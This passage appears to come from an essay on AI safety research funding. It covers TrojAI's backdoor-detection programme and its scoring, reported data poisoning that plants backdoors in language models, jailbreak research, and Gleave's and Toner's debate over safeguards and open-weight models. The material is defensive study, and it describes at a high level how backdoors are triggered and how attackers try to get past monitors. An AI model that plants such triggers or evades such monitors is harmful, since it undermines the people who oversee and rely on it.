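TrojAI also began in 2019, under IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It dealt with backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger. For example, a vision system might read every stop sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. Research teams sent their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with backdoors.

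TrojAI set a numerical target. A detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor, and its score was the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the right answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In early rounds the target was about 0.35, half of that. A detector would reach it by giving the right answer a probability of 71% every time. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, since a detector that gives the right answer a probability of only 1% scores 4.6 on that model.

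Some teams met the target on image classifiers. The target was a good measure of progress but a poor guide to when the work was finished, because backdoors were common in the test and are presumably rare elsewhere. If only one in 1,000 models has a backdoor, a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models would flag about 100 clean ones, and its user would soon start ignoring its warnings.

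TrojAI's final report, by Reese and colleagues (2026), credits the programme with mapping the threat and developing the basic methods of detection, but lists unsolved challenges, including "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. The institute published the test models and software, so others can continue the work. They have reason to, because Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

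Neither programme ended because it had solved its problem. A fixed end date forces a team to hand over something usable and lets its members leave without claiming to have solved the problem. But people outside the programme may wrongly take its closure as a sign that the problem has gone away.

### What recent calls for proposals ask for

Funders haven't concluded that work on jailbreak resistance is finished, but they list it among many other problems. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety, including jailbreaks, and expected to spend about $40 million. The list also included ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that later training doesn't bring it back, and alternatives to training models on known attacks. This suggests more interest in new methods than in more patching.

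AISI's Challenge Fund, also from 2025, offered £5 million of public money in grants of up to £200,000, with safeguards as one of its priorities. A grant of that size can support a small university team for a year or two, but it can't pay for anything like the 700,000 hours of computing that OpenAI used to search for jailbreaks. These grants therefore make most sense for ideas that a company hasn't tried.

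FAR.AI's programme offers $2 million for research on the safety of open-weight models, an area where the companies with the best safeguards have little to sell. Gleave estimates that an experimental training run costs about $100,000 for a small model and about $2 million for a larger one, so the whole programme would pay for about twenty small runs or one large run.

### Gleave, Toner and the next grant

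Gleave worked on robustness to attack for about a decade, and for most of that time he doubted that anyone would solve the problem. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one important case, stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many turns. An attacker can fool an image classifier with a change too small to see, but to get this help from a language model, the attacker has to make it understand the harmful request and keep helping for thousands of words without triggering any monitor.

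Gleave's argument explains why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so well on FAR.AI's leaderboard. But the leaderboard used no adaptive attacks, and Gleave thinks a determined expert could break either company's defences in weeks. He is also much less hopeful about open-weight models and about cybersecurity, where the same request may come from an attacker or a defender. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

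If Gleave is right, a funder should be reluctant to pay for another classifier for a leading closed model. He describes the remaining work there as mainly an engineering and business problem, and the companies can pay for it. The next grant would do more for open-weight models, for reducing over-refusal, or for a shared scale, so that one company doesn't ignore what another treats as an emergency. Gleave has an interest in funding for open-weight models because his organisation runs a grant programme for it, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

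Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restricting access can't be the main answer to misuse. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, cheaper models that nobody controls will soon be able to do the same. Keeping that help out of reach would require monitoring more and more people and computers, with less and less success.

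She still wants to keep safeguards. The gap between the best models and the widely available ones gives society what she calls an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what is coming and can prepare. Safeguards and delayed releases can lengthen it. She suggests using the time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop broader vaccines and help power grid and water system operators improve their security. She offers these as examples and notes that she isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity.

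The value of a safeguard grant depends on how long the buffer lasts, as the earlier invented example shows. Halving the 20% of attackers who got past the safeguards would prevent 90 deaths a year. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the improvement prevents only 45 deaths in total. From then on, all attackers can use the unguarded model, and expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year. A grant that made each attack 5% less deadly would then prevent 50 deaths a year, whichever model the attackers used.

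A short buffer is also a problem for Toner's approach. In 2025, she wrote that capabilities often took a couple of years to become cheap. AISI's mid-2026 estimate for cyber abilities was four to seven months, and Gleave points out that some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates. Toner concedes that very fast progress might leave too little time. This gives funders a reason to pay for vaccines and better-defended hospitals before the dangerous ability exists, instead of waiting until a company announces it.

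The two agree on more than their conclusions suggest, since Gleave also wants a more resilient society and Toner welcomes some delay. They would probably disagree about a grant for safeguards on open-weight models. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one of the methods Gleave is most optimistic about. If it holds up against people who try to train the model on that material later, it could lengthen the buffer by years. But it protects only the models whose developers use it, and the falling costs Toner describes mean that more developers could train a model without it. A funder could learn how much time the method adds from a few of the $100,000 training runs, followed by serious attempts to restore the missing knowledge, but training runs can't show how many developers would adopt it.
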